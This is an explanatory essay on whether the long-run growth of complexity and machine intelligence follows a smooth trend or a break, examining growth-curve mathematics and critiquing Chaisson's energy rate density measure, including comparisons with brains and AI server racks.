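# Long-run growth of complexity and machine intelligence: smooth trend or break?

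## What continuous and discontinuous growth mean

Researchers in several fields have tried to describe the history of the universe, of life or of humanity with a single rising curve. Some plot the energy that flows through each gram of a galaxy, an animal or an engine. Others plot world population or economic output, or measure the shrinking gaps between major events since the first cells. Many of these curves steepen towards the present, and the people who draw them disagree about what will happen once machines become more capable than humans. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, treats such machines as one more milestone in a long series. The forecaster Theodore Modis fits a curve that levels off to the same kind of history. The economist Robin Hanson expects a new and much faster period of growth, and the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines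 able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on the intelligence explosion.

People often describe the disagreement as one between "continuous" and "discontinuous" growth, and then misunderstand each other because "continuous" sounds like "slow". Continuous growth can be fast, and some smooth curves even reach infinity on a date we can calculate in advance.

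### Three growth curves

Let x be the quantity, whatever it is, and t the time. A simple family of growth laws is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

where a is a positive constant and b sets how strongly size feeds back on growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^b.

If b = 0, the growth rate equals a at every size, so growth is exponential. The solution is x = x0·e^(a·t), where x0 is the starting value, and the doubling time is ln 2/a. At 2% a year, every doubling takes 34.7 years.

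If b is above 0, the growth rate rises as x rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth is hyperbolic. The easiest way to see where this leads is to follow 1/x^b instead of x. The equation makes 1/x^b fall at a constant speed, a·b. It starts at 1/x0^b, so it hits zero at

t* = 1/(a·b·x0^b)

and when 1/x^b is zero, x is infinite. Mathematicians call t* a finite-time singularity. Since a·x0^b is just the growth rate at the start, t* equals 1 divided by b times that rate. Something growing at 2% a year with b = 1 has 50 years left. With b = 0.1 it has 500. Weak feedback postpones the singularity without removing it.

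Logistic growth needs a different equation, because it has a ceiling K:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As x nears the ceiling K, the bracket approaches 0. Growth speeds up until x reaches half of K, the inflection point, and then slows. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of the sheep that settlers brought to Tasmania around 1800, which multiplied freely until food ran short.

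The three curves compared here all start at 1 and initially grow at 2% (slightly less for the logistic curve, which has a ceiling of 100). The hyperbola has b = 1.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 2.20 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 2.62 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 100 | 7.39 | – | 6.95 |
| 230 | 99.5 | – | 50 |
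| 400 | 2,981 | – | 96.8 |

Fifty years of slightly noisy data would not be enough to tell the exponential from the logistic curve, although only the logistic curve is approaching a ceiling. The hyperbola takes half the time between its start and the point where it becomes infinite to double once. It later grows from 5 to 50 in nine years and from 50 to 500 in under eleven months.

Sornette and Cauwels describe a stepwise version of the same process, in which a population grows at 2% until it doubles, then at 4% until it doubles again, then at 8%, and so on. The doublings take 34.65 years, 17.33 years, 8.66 years and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 69.3 years. This total is longer than 50 years because the growth rate stays constant during each doubling, while on the smooth curve it rises continuously.

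They also point out that a hyperbola can look flatter than an exponential for most of its course. An exponential that starts at 1 and matches the hyperbola's 50 in year 49 grows at a steady 8% a year. By year 40 it has reached 24, while the hyperbola has reached only 5. The hyperbola is less steep than the exponential until about year 46.

Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes several equations that lie between the two. For instance, if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of x, the result is a double exponential, x = exp(e^t − 1) in suitable units, which soon becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. If the growth rate rises with the square of the logarithm, x reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a true singularity. A graph of past data will rarely show which of these equations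 growth is following.

### Reading the graphs

All fast growth looks flat and then suddenly steep on ordinary axes, so authors in this field nearly always use logarithmic scales, on which equal distances represent equal multiples.

A semi-logarithmic graph has a logarithmic scale for the quantity and a linear scale for time. On this graph, an exponential is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A hyperbola bends upwards and becomes vertical at t*. A logistic curve starts as a straight line and flattens out at its ceiling.

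A double-logarithmic graph also puts time on a logarithmic scale, so the reader has to check which date time is measured from. If the axis shows the time remaining until t*, a hyperbola becomes a straight line with a steepness of 1/b. On the same axes, exponential and logistic curves flatten as t* approaches.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, plots estimates of world economic output on all three kinds of axes. The estimates run from 10,000 BCE, when output was about $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. On plain axes, the series is nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. On semi-logarithmic axes, it still bends upwards, and the best straight line fits badly. On double-logarithmic axes, with time counting down to 2047, a straight line fits very well, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations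 from it. The year 2047 is the median date at which output becomes infinite in a statistical model that Roodman fitted to the data, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Still, plotting the data this way assumes a singularity at a chosen date, and counting back from another year would bend the line.

Plotting the proportional growth rate against size, both on logarithmic scales, avoids having to choose a date. If the rate is a·x^b, where x is size, the points lie on a straight line of slope b. A flat line means exponential growth and a rising line means hyperbolic growth. Logistic growth gives a curve that drops as size nears its ceiling.

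Mistakes about these axes are common even among people who have written a good deal on the subject. Chaisson, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly as well, describe a straight line on double-logarithmic axes as exponential. It is a power law. If time on that axis runs down to a fixed date, the difference is large, since a rising power law reaches infinity on that date and an exponential never does. Kelly's main point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) survives the slip, at least for exponentials. Such a curve seems to shoot up at whatever year the chart happens to stop, so Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the great moment had arrived. A hyperbola is different because t* stays where it is as time passes. Scott Alexander, in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, argues that an Egyptian, a Roman and a Victorian economist with modern methods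 would all have extrapolated world output to infinity in roughly the early 21st century. (The title refers to what happened next: around 1960 doubling times stopped shrinking.)

### Smooth curves that explode

The hyperbola is smooth at every moment before t*. It has no jumps or kinks, and its growth rate also varies smoothly. The same equation with the same constants describes year 1 and year 49. So showing that progress has been or will be continuous does not rule out an explosion.

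No real quantity becomes infinite, and some economists have rejected hyperbolic models for this reason. Sandberg cites two who require any plausible theory of knowledge to keep knowledge finite at all times, which leaves exponential growth as the only case they allow. He thinks this requirement is too strict because a model can describe the past and near future well and fail later, just as Newton's theory of gravity fails near the points where it gives infinite values. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpret the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime around the date the model gives for it.

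Sornette and Cauwels illustrate a singularity with a dripping tap. As the neck of water holding the drop gets thinner, the stress on it rises and it thins faster. The equations for the neck reach a singularity, and the real neck breaks. The equations give a good idea of when this will happen, but they cannot describe the falling drop. Similarly, a hyperbolic fit to history, if it holds, implies that the present pattern must end by a certain date, but it doesn't show whether a boom, a collapse or a gentle slowdown will follow.

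### Three things people call a discontinuity

The simplest kind of discontinuity is a jump in level. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures these jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new design now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. By this measure, the first nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. The group found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the share among all trends is probably lower.

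Growth can also change its rate without any jump. AI Impacts found that book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. The two kinds are easy to confuse at the moment of change. According to Grace (2020), the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, and then five successive Egyptian pyramids raised the record to 146.5 metres in about a century. The first of them looks like a huge jump, but Grace takes it to be the start of a faster rate. (The faster rate did not last. Nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.)

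In the third sense, growth is discontinuous when the mechanism driving it changes, even if the change doesn't show in the curve. Alexander, who credits the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that the Industrial Revolution was such a change. Before it, extra output mostly went to feeding a larger population, but afterwards it raised income per person. On this view, total output stayed on the same hyperbola throughout. Roodman's test counts against this view, because 19th-century growth was well above what his model predicted from earlier centuries.

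For the first two meanings, whether there is a discontinuity depends on the trend one extrapolates. For the record size of British warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts finds eleven jumps of more than ten years in tonnage and six in displacement if it assumes linear or exponential progress, but none if it assumes a hyperbola. Sparse data also make discontinuities hard to identify, because a sudden jump and a very steep rise look alike when measurements are far apart. The first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart.

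Debates about AI use "continuous" in another sense. "Takeoff" means the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and Matthew Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, calls a takeoff continuous if it roughly matches what one would have expected from extrapolating past progress. This definition concerns predictability and has little to do with mathematical continuity. *continuous takeoff is a bad name* illustrates the difference with two shapes. An S-curve is continuous but very hard to extrapolate before its inflection point, while a regular staircase is discontinuous at every step but easy to extrapolate after the first three.

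If machines began to improve machines, the main change would be in the mechanism of growth. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. If the steps became fast enough soon enough, people living through it might not notice the difference between this and a discontinuity.

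### Senses of "singularity"

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Five senses of "singularity" cover most of what follows.

- In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable value, as the hyperbola does at t*.
- Chaisson uses the word for any major evolutionary milestone, so that the origin of life was one and there have been many.
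- For Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay made the term famous, it is a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events, because minds greater than theirs will be shaping them.
- The inventor Ray Kurzweil means the outcome of accelerating technological change, which he models as growth whose rate itself grows exponentially.
- Good's idea, which he called an intelligence explosion, is that of machines that design better machines, which design better ones again.

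Only the first of these involves an actual infinity. Sandberg complains that critics have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assumed that all of them do. Kurzweil's curve, for example, is a double exponential, which stays finite.

### Why the measure matters

Complexity is harder to measure than population or economic output because the relevant sciences have not agreed on a definition. Chaisson recounts that biologists have proposed the size of the working part of the genome, the number of cell types, the specialisation of cells, and the variety of an animal's form and behaviour. None of these applies to a star. Chaisson uses energy rate density, the energy passing through each gram of a system per second, largely because he can measure it for almost anything. That is a fair practical reason, but it does not show that energy rate density is the same thing as complexity.

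The choice of measure can decide the shape of the curve. If the number of possible arrangements of a system doubles every year, that number grows exponentially, but the same growth measured in bits, which are logarithms of the number, is a straight line rising by one bit a year. A change of measure can even hide a singularity. If the hyperbola in the table is rescored as x/(1 + x), which cannot exceed 1, the score rises gradually from 0.5 to 1 over the fifty years.

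People can also draw different conclusions from the same data. Modis collected turning points in evolution and history, estimated how much complexity each had added, and found that a logistic curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same turning points and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade. Even when two series have the same shape, the causes may differ. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) criticises earlier work for assuming that one process produced both the hyperbola in world population and the hyperbola in lists of milestones. In the population series, the number of people itself follows the curve, and the milestones need a separate model.

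## How energy rate density is measured, from galaxies to computers

Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Harvard, uses energy rate density to rank a galaxy, an oak tree and a jet engine by complexity on a single scale. He writes energy rate density as Φm and usually gives it in ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g), where 10,000 erg/s/g equals 1 watt per kilogram.

### Why energy, and why per gram

A star releases vastly more energy than an amoeba, so ranking complexity by total energy would put the star first, an order few people would accept. Chaisson takes it for granted that any living thing is more complex than any star, and dividing energy by mass puts the amoeba ahead. So an intuition about which things are complex came before the measure and helped to choose it.

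Entropy production (roughly, how fast a system turns concentrated energy into dispersed heat) and information content are more popular measures of complexity among researchers than energy rate density. Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, objects that scientists have not agreed on how to define or measure either of them, whereas energy has clear units and a settled meaning. His most concrete evidence against information comes from DNA. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014) lists 3.2 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, for the human genome and about 133 billion for the lungfish genome. It also lists some 22,300 genes for humans and 57,000 for apples. These figures are a good reason not to rank species by genome size, but there are other ways to measure information. Chaisson also suspects that information is a kind of energy, though he admits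 he can't prove it.

Others had treated energy as central before Chaisson. Alfred Lotka, a mathematician, wrote about the energetics of evolution in 1922. The anthropologist Leslie White connected the development of human culture with rising energy use per person in 1959, and the biophysicist Harold Morowitz published *Energy Flow in Biology* in 1968. The ratio was also already familiar under other names. *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (Chaisson, 2022) points out that astronomers call it the luminosity-to-mass ratio, biologists the specific metabolic rate and engineers the horsepower-to-weight ratio. Chaisson added the comparison across all these fields.

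Chaisson's definition of complexity has changed. In 2015 he offered two ways to measure it, by the information needed to describe a system or by the energy flowing through it per unit of mass. By 2022 he offered only the second, energy rate density. But if complexity is defined as energy rate density, complex systems have high values by definition, and the data can't be evidence that the two are linked. The figures are informative only to someone who already has another way of judging which systems are complex.

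### Working out the figures

The Sun gives off 4 × 10^33 ergs a second and has a mass of 2 × 10^33 grams, so its energy rate density is 2 erg/s/g, or a fifth of a milliwatt per kilogram.

Chaisson assumes that a human adult eats 2,700 kilocalories of food a day and weighs 70 kg. A kilocalorie is 4.2 × 10^10 ergs, so the adult uses 1.13 × 10^14 ergs a day, or 1.3 × 10^9 ergs a second, about as much as a 130-watt bulb. Dividing by 70,000 grams gives roughly 19,000 erg/s/g, which he rounds to 20,000. A person's energy flow per gram is nearly ten thousand times the Sun's.

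The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but takes 20–25% of its energy, so its energy rate density is 10 to 12.5 times the body's average. Brains use about as much energy at rest as they do in activity, which makes the resting body the better baseline. A resting adult needs 1,680 kilocalories a day, or 12,000 erg/s/g, and this puts the brain between 120,000 and 150,000. Chaisson uses the higher figure. (His 2015 and 2022 papers round it up to 200,000.)

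For human society, Chaisson takes the 18 terawatts that people used around 2010, which is 1.8 × 10^20 ergs a second, and divides by the mass of 7 billion people. At 50 kg each, an average that allows for children, they weigh 3.5 × 10^14 grams. This gives about 500,000 erg/s/g, about 25 times the value for a single human body. He repeated the calculation in 2022 with 20 terawatts and 8 billion people and again got 500,000, because population had grown about as fast as energy use.

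### Galaxies, stars, plants and animals

Galaxies range from about 0.01 to 50 erg/s/g, and most ordinary ones are near 0.1. The Milky Way shines as brightly as 30 billion Suns and contains the mass of 200 billion, so its value is 0.15 times the Sun's, or 0.3 erg/s/g. This figure leaves out dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity seems to hold the galaxy together. Including it lowers the figure to about 0.1 (Chaisson, 2011, *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric*).

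Most stars have values between 2 and 1,000 erg/s/g. The Sun began at about 1 and should reach 120 as a red giant, billions of years from now, before its burnt-out core falls to a few thousandths. Heavier stars reach higher values, and Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, gives 4,000 for a star of ten solar masses late in its life, when it is fusing oxygen. This is more than four times his average for plants, so the measure separates living from lifeless things less cleanly than the averages suggest.

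Chaisson calculates the average for plants from totals for the whole biosphere. Making a gram of plant matter takes 1.7 × 10^11 ergs of sunlight, and plants make about 2 × 10^17 grams a year, so they use about 10^21 ergs a second. Dividing by the 1.2 × 10^18 grams of living matter on Earth gives about 900 erg/s/g. For particular kinds of plant, he scales this figure by how efficiently they turn sunlight into chemical energy. Algae, which are 0.1% efficient, come out at 900 erg/s/g, pines at 5,500, oaks at 7,200, wheat at 13,500, and maize and sugarcane at 22,500. This ranking roughly matches the order in which the groups appeared.

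Scaling by efficiency assumes that all plants have the same mass per unit of sunlight they receive, which is far from true. A forest stores decades of growth as wood, while algae multiply quickly and weigh very little. Chaisson reports that nearly half of the world's photosynthesis takes place in the sea and that over 99% of living mass is on land. If nearly half of the energy goes through less than 1% of the mass, marine algae should score roughly 40,000 erg/s/g or more. The simplest organisms in the series would then score higher than maize, and the series would no longer rise steadily over time.

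Fish, amphibians and reptiles mostly use between 2,000 and 10,000 erg/s/g at rest, and most mammals use between 10,000 and 100,000. Birds use about 100,000, although Chaisson warns that there is little data on resting birds and that the figure may reflect activity. A horse uses 8,000 erg/s/g at rest and 500,000 at maximum exertion, which is the same rate per gram that he estimates for human society as a whole.

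### People and their machines

Chaisson gives two further series, for human societies and for machines, in his 2012 paper.

| System | Date | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 years ago | 30,000 |
| Early farmers | 10,000 years ago | 100,000 |
| Industrial societies | from about 200 years ago | 500,000 |
| Richest countries | around 2010 | 2 million |
| Steam engines | before 1878 | 10,000 |
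| Otto's four-stroke engine | 1878 | 40,000 |
| Daimler's petrol engine | 1899 | 220,000 |
| Wright brothers' engine | 1903 | 1 million |
| Liberty aircraft engine | First World War | 7.5 million |
| Early jet engines | Second World War | 10 million |
| Boeing 707 | 1959 | 23 million |
| F-35 fighter | 2010s | 82 million |
| ENIAC computer | 1940s | 64,000 |
| UNIVAC computer | 1950s | 95,000 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1970s | 320,000 |
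| Desktop computer | 1990 | 200,000 |
| MacBook laptop | around 2010 | 280,000 |

Estimates of prehistoric people's energy use come from archaeological remains and studies of present-day hunting groups. Chaisson starts with a 40 kg human ancestor who needed 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, and estimates that fire roughly doubled energy use per gram. For early farmers, he assumes a body of 50 kg and energy use of 12,000 kilocalories a day. Much of the increase came from draught animals, which typically deliver 600 watts, compared with about 75 for a working person.

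The last step in the human series compares different groups. The world average is still 500,000, and only countries such as the United States reach 2 million. Chaisson gives the 2022 figures in watts per kilogram. The world average is 50, with Kuwait at 250, the United States at 200, China at 70, India at 15 and Afghanistan at 2. The American figure rose from 150 to 200 between 1950 and 1975 and has been roughly level since about 1980. Worldwide, city dwellers average about 70 and rural residents about 28. Washington, at 150, uses nearly twice as much per kilogram of resident as New York.

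Some of these results are hard to accept as a ranking of complexity. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia rank far above Japan and Switzerland, probably more because of cheap oil and air conditioning than because their societies are more complex. Afghanistan, at 2 watts per kilogram, ranks below the hunter-gatherers of 300,000 years ago, at 3. Food alone supplies an adult with about 2 watts per kilogram, so the national statistics evidently leave it out, while the prehistoric estimates include it.

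The computer figures are easy to reproduce. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, drew 50 kilowatts and weighed 8.5 tons, while the laptop draws 60 watts and weighs 2.2 kg. The laptop's energy rate density is therefore a little over four times ENIAC's, and slightly lower than the Cray-1's. Chaisson suggests that the growth of energy rate density parallels Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every 18 months, and may even be the reason for it. His data do not support this. Doubling every 18 months means a tenfold increase in five years, but the energy rate density of these computers grew only about fourfold in more than half a century. Energy rate density measures how much electrical power a computer uses per gram, and barely reflects what the computer can do with that power. Chaisson does say that he is measuring complexity and not intelligence, and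 this distinction matters for his view that thinking machines are one more milestone.

Aircraft have far higher energy rate densities than computers. Chaisson attributes this to the greater complexity of moving in three dimensions, as birds and flying insects also do. A more ordinary explanation is that flying takes a lot of power and designers keep aircraft as light as they can. At least one of the aircraft figures also looks wrong. He gives 27 million erg/s/g for the Boeing 747-400, but the 110 megawatts and 180 tons he quotes for it yield only 6 or 7 million.

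### How much depends on the choices

Chaisson divides society's energy use by the mass of people's bodies, leaving out the mass of everything they have built. He argues that the flow of energy through the human social network is what matters, so he includes the energy that heats a building but not the building's mass. An American uses about 9.9 kilowatts, or about 200 watts per kilogram for a body mass of 50 kg. Adding one 1.6-tonne car per person to the mass would lower the figure to 6 watts per kilogram, between the values for hunter-gatherers and the first farmers. Including houses and roads would lower it further.

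The figure for cars is very sensitive to the assumptions. In 2012 Chaisson assumed that an average car weighs 1.6 tonnes, burns a million kilocalories of petrol a day and runs for six hours, which gives about 1.2 million erg/s/g. But his figures for the human body and for society are averages over the whole day, and averaged that way the car's figure falls to 300,000, below society's. The assumed fuel consumption is also very high, since a million kilocalories is about 125 litres of petrol, more than two full tanks. A car that burned 5 litres a day would average about 12,000 erg/s/g, which is lower than the figure for the human body.

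Ten years later Chaisson used a different method. He multiplied the power of a 130-kilowatt engine by an efficiency of 20% and divided by the car's mass of 1.5 tonnes, which gave about 200,000 erg/s/g. But horsepower ratings normally measure an engine's output. To count all the energy that passes through the car, as he does for the Sun and the body, he should divide by the efficiency instead of multiplying. That gives 4.3 million erg/s/g at full power, more than 300 times the value for the lightly used car.

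Uncertainty on this scale would still leave the human body well above the Sun, since its energy rate density is nearly ten thousand times higher. The uncertainty matters much more for animals, brains, cars and societies. Nearly all of them lie between 2,000 and a few million erg/s/g, and other reasonable measurement choices would put them in a different order.

On his main graph, Chaisson plots each kind of system at the time it first appeared, but most of the values come from examples that exist today. For instance, he plots animals at 500 million years ago with a value of 40,000 erg/s/g. That is the average for mammals, which appeared only about 200 million years ago. If the first fish were like modern ones, around 4,000 would be more accurate for that date. He plots plants at 3 billion years ago with a value of 900, but that average comes from a biosphere that is mostly forest, and the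 first forests grew less than 400 million years ago.

Chaisson also decides which systems belong on the graph. The 2022 version leaves out exploding stars, viruses, bankrupt cities and collapsed states because he regards their energy flows as too high or too low to sustain order. Microbes can reach several hundred watts per kilogram when they feed, far above the human brain, and he treats such bursts as outliers. He argues that the curve should show successful systems, and that exceptions are normal in any summary of nature. But he also treats a falling energy rate density as a sign of failure, so his rule for choosing systems makes the curve more likely to rise.

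## What the energy curve says about machine intelligence

Chaisson used energy rate density to assess the technological singularity in a 2012 chapter for a book of essays on the subject. He had not looked closely at the idea before then, and he distrusts forecasts in general. He concluded that the singularity is probably real and approaching, but no more important than many earlier turning points, such as the origin of life or of language.

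### One milestone among many

Chaisson's figures show energy rate density rising at an accelerating pace. The Milky Way took about 12 billion years to increase its energy rate density tenfold. Vertebrates took about 300 million years to do the same, from fish to mammals, and human societies have increased theirs about seventeenfold in the last 300,000 years. He thinks the same process operates in all these phases: energy flows through systems, and those that take in too little or too much disappear.

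On Chaisson's energy measure, engines and aircraft rose about two-thousandfold between 1878 and the 2010s, far faster than society did, and some machines now score higher than the people who built them. When Chaisson adds the machine curve to the society curve, the total grows faster than exponentially. He accepts that machines are overtaking people on this measure, but he sees nothing in the data that sets the coming singularity apart from the emergence of stars, the first cells, many-celled organisms and language, which also went beyond what came before them.

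Chaisson says in the chapter that his data are not reliable enough to show whether machines will dominate people, merge with them or live alongside them. He thinks coexistence is quite possible, because stars did not replace galaxies and animals did not replace plants. But he also says that most complex systems have died out, so the precedents support either outcome. He still ends by arguing that people should not and could not halt the growth of machines, given the natural rise of his curves. His claim that people could not halt it is a forecast, which conflicts with his view that evolution can't be predicted. Nor can a curve show that people should not try, especially when it leaves open whether they survive.

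Machine intelligence could be one milestone among many and still be a very abrupt one. In Chaisson's data, the step from biology to culture shortened the time needed for a tenfold rise in energy rate density more than a thousandfold, from about 300 million years to about 250,000. Another step of that size would shorten it to about 200 years, and the energy rate density of engines has already risen faster than that.

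Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life’s Energy and Information*, dispute the biological part of the curve. They reworked Chaisson's estimates and found no support for the claim that more advanced forms of life use more energy per gram. They argue that most living things stay within the same limits, around 1 watt per kilogram (10,000 erg/s/g). They also argue that the high energy use of modern civilisation is more likely a warning of collapse than a sign of order. If they are right, the curve rises in jumps between classes of system, and the history of life shows no steady rise for machines to continue.

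### What the axes do to the curve

Chaisson's main graph covers 14 billion years on a linear time scale, and he describes its steepening curve as exponential. In *Internalizing Null Extraterrestrial "Signals"* (2014), he calls a later version of the graph semi-logarithmic. On those axes, a line that keeps steepening means growth faster than exponential, so he understates the growth by calling it exponential.

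The second graph, which compares societies with machines over the last few million years, has logarithmic scales on both axes. The straight lines that Chaisson calls exponential are therefore power laws, and time counts back from the present. If T is the number of years ago, a straight line means

Φm = C/T^k

where C and k are constants. This is a hyperbola whose finite-time singularity falls on the date of the chart.

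*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) lists estimates for a series of societies, two of them revised from his 2012 figures. The table uses this list to compare exponential and power-law growth. The exponential grows at a constant rate from the first value to the last. The power law has k = 0.28 and passes through the value for early farmers. All values are in erg/s/g.

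| Society | Years ago | Chaisson's estimate | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines | 3 million | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 | 40,000 | 360,000 | 39,000 |
| Early farmers | 10,000 | 100,000 | 495,000 | 100,000 |
| Industrial societies | 200 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| World average today | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 | infinite |

The exponential fits very poorly, since it implies that hunter-gatherers used nearly three-quarters as much energy per gram as people do now. The power law fits the first four estimates almost perfectly but gives an infinite value for today.

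That infinity comes from counting back from the present, and its date would move with the date of the chart. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so anyone drawing such a chart has to put the present at some small number of years ago, and the choice matters a great deal. Today's world average of 500,000 fits the line 32 years before its end, and the richest countries' 2 million fits less than three months before its end. Read literally, the line would put the singularity one of those two distances away, depending on whose energy use represents the present, but five rounded estimates can't support either date.

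Adding the energy rate density of machines to that of society creates further problems. Suppose someone has £99 in an account that pays 1% a year and £1 in another that pays 10%. The total grows by 1.09% in the first year, and its growth rate then rises towards 10% as the second account comes to hold most of the money. The total grows faster than exponentially, although each account grows exponentially and the total never grows by more than 10% a year. An upward bend in the sum of two series therefore doesn't show runaway growth. Energy rate densities also can't be added in this way, because the value for a combined system is its total energy flow divided by its total mass. And Chaisson's figure for society already includes the fuel and electricity that engines and computers use, so his sum counts that energy twice.

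### Modis's comment and Chaisson's replies

In a comment printed at the end of the chapter, Theodore Modis calls energy rate density the best attempt he has seen at measuring complexity rigorously, but he objects to some of the results. He writes that nobody will accept that riding a bicycle is ten times as complex as playing the violin, or that a jet engine is a thousand times as complex as a mammal. By the chapter's figures, the first ratio is four (200,000 erg/s/g for cycling and 50,000 for the violin), but his objection still holds. Cycling scores higher because it takes more effort, and a beginner on the violin may well use as much energy as a soloist.

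Modis also thinks that both lines on the second graph are S-curves. He sees the machine line already levelling off, and suspects that subjective estimates of prehistoric energy use have hidden a similar bend in the line for society. He infers from this that the growth of complexity is about to slow, which agrees with his own forecasts.

The visible bend is weaker evidence than it looks. Steady exponential growth also flattens on these axes, so a flattening line need not be an S-curve. For engines, though, the numbers themselves support Modis. Energy rate density doubled about every 5 years between Otto's engine of 1878 and the Liberty engine of the First World War. From then until the Boeing 707 it doubled about every 25 years, and from the 707 to the F-35 about every 30. (Some of the slowdown may come from a change in what Chaisson weighs, since the early values are for engines alone and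 some later ones are for whole aircraft.)

Modis also takes the shortening of successive S-curves as a sign that the larger curve containing them is nearing its ceiling. But shortening cycles are equally typical of hyperbolic growth, which has no ceiling.

Chaisson answered complaints of this kind in his 2014 review of the science behind big history, the study of the past from the Big Bang onwards. He accepts the ranking that Modis finds absurd, saying that jet aircraft may well be a hundred times as complex as a thinking mammal. He argues that machines do things bodies can't, and invites doubters to clean a carpet with their brains or beat an iPhone at checkers. The checkers example fits poorly with his insistence that he is measuring complexity, not intelligence. An iPhone wins at checkers because of its program, and the same phone running a bad program at the same power would lose despite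 having the same energy rate density.

The two men largely agree about S-curves. Chaisson thinks his main curve is probably the sum of many S-curves, and he already sees a plateau in engines, aircraft and perhaps society as a whole. They disagree about whether another S-curve is about to begin, which can't be determined from the shape of the earlier ones. Chaisson sees no scientific reason for the overall curve to stop rising, because some new system, perhaps a union of people and machines, would take over from those that level off.

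### Brains, hearts and server racks

Energy rate density is a very poor guide to intelligence in animals, so it may not be a good one for machines. Chaisson gives about 150,000 erg/s/g for the human brain, 100,000 for a mouse's and 50,000 for those of lizards and insects. Among mammals, the value stays roughly constant while brain size varies a thousandfold. It is several times higher in newborn babies' brains than in adults', and hard thinking barely changes it.

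Other organs match or exceed the brain in power per gram. In Chaisson's energy budget for the body, the brain uses 20 watts, the heart 15 and the kidneys 8. A human heart weighs only about 300 grams, so it uses roughly 500,000 erg/s/g, more than three times as much as the brain. Chaisson puts the heart and the gut about level with the brain and finds this reasonable because losing any of them is fatal. But that shows only that these organs are vital, and a very simple part can be vital too.

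The obvious machine to test is a current AI server rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, is a single cabinet holding 72 processors for training and running AI models. By Nvidia's figures, it draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.36 tonnes, which works out to 88 watts per kilogram, or 880,000 erg/s/g.

| System | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| Human body | 20,000 |
| ENIAC computer, 1940s | 64,000 |
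| Mouse brain | 100,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| MacBook laptop, around 2010 | 280,000 |
| iPhone 4 | 300,000 |
| Human heart | 500,000 |
| Titan supercomputer, early 2010s | 500,000 or more |
| Nvidia AI rack, 2024 | 880,000 |
| Boeing 707, 1959 | 23 million |
| F-35 fighter | 82 million |

A higher energy rate density doesn't imply greater intelligence, so the AI rack's score, about six times that of a human brain, is weak evidence that machines are overtaking people. The laptop also scores higher than the brain, and laptops did so before any could hold a conversation. An airliner from 1959 scores 26 times as high as the rack. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second, and the rack, built about eighty years later, can do more than ten trillion times as many simple operations, while energy rate density rose only about fourteenfold.

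The result also depends on what counts as part of the machine. Chaisson leaves out the rest of the body when he calculates the value for a brain, so one could fairly leave out the rack's frame, cables and cooling and weigh only the processors. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, uses up to 700 watts, most of it in a piece of silicon weighing about 1.5 grams. That is about 4 billion erg/s/g, nearly fifty times the value for the F-35 and more than 25,000 times that for the human brain. Including the concrete and steel of the data centre would push the figure far below the rack's. The same AI system, running the same program and giving the same answers, can therefore rank above every aircraft or below the brain.

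### Why ability and energy flow come apart

The amount of useful work a computer does depends on three things:

results per second per gram = (energy per second per gram) × (operations per unit of energy) × (results per operation)

Energy rate density is only the first term on the right. Chip designers mostly work on the second and programmers on the third.

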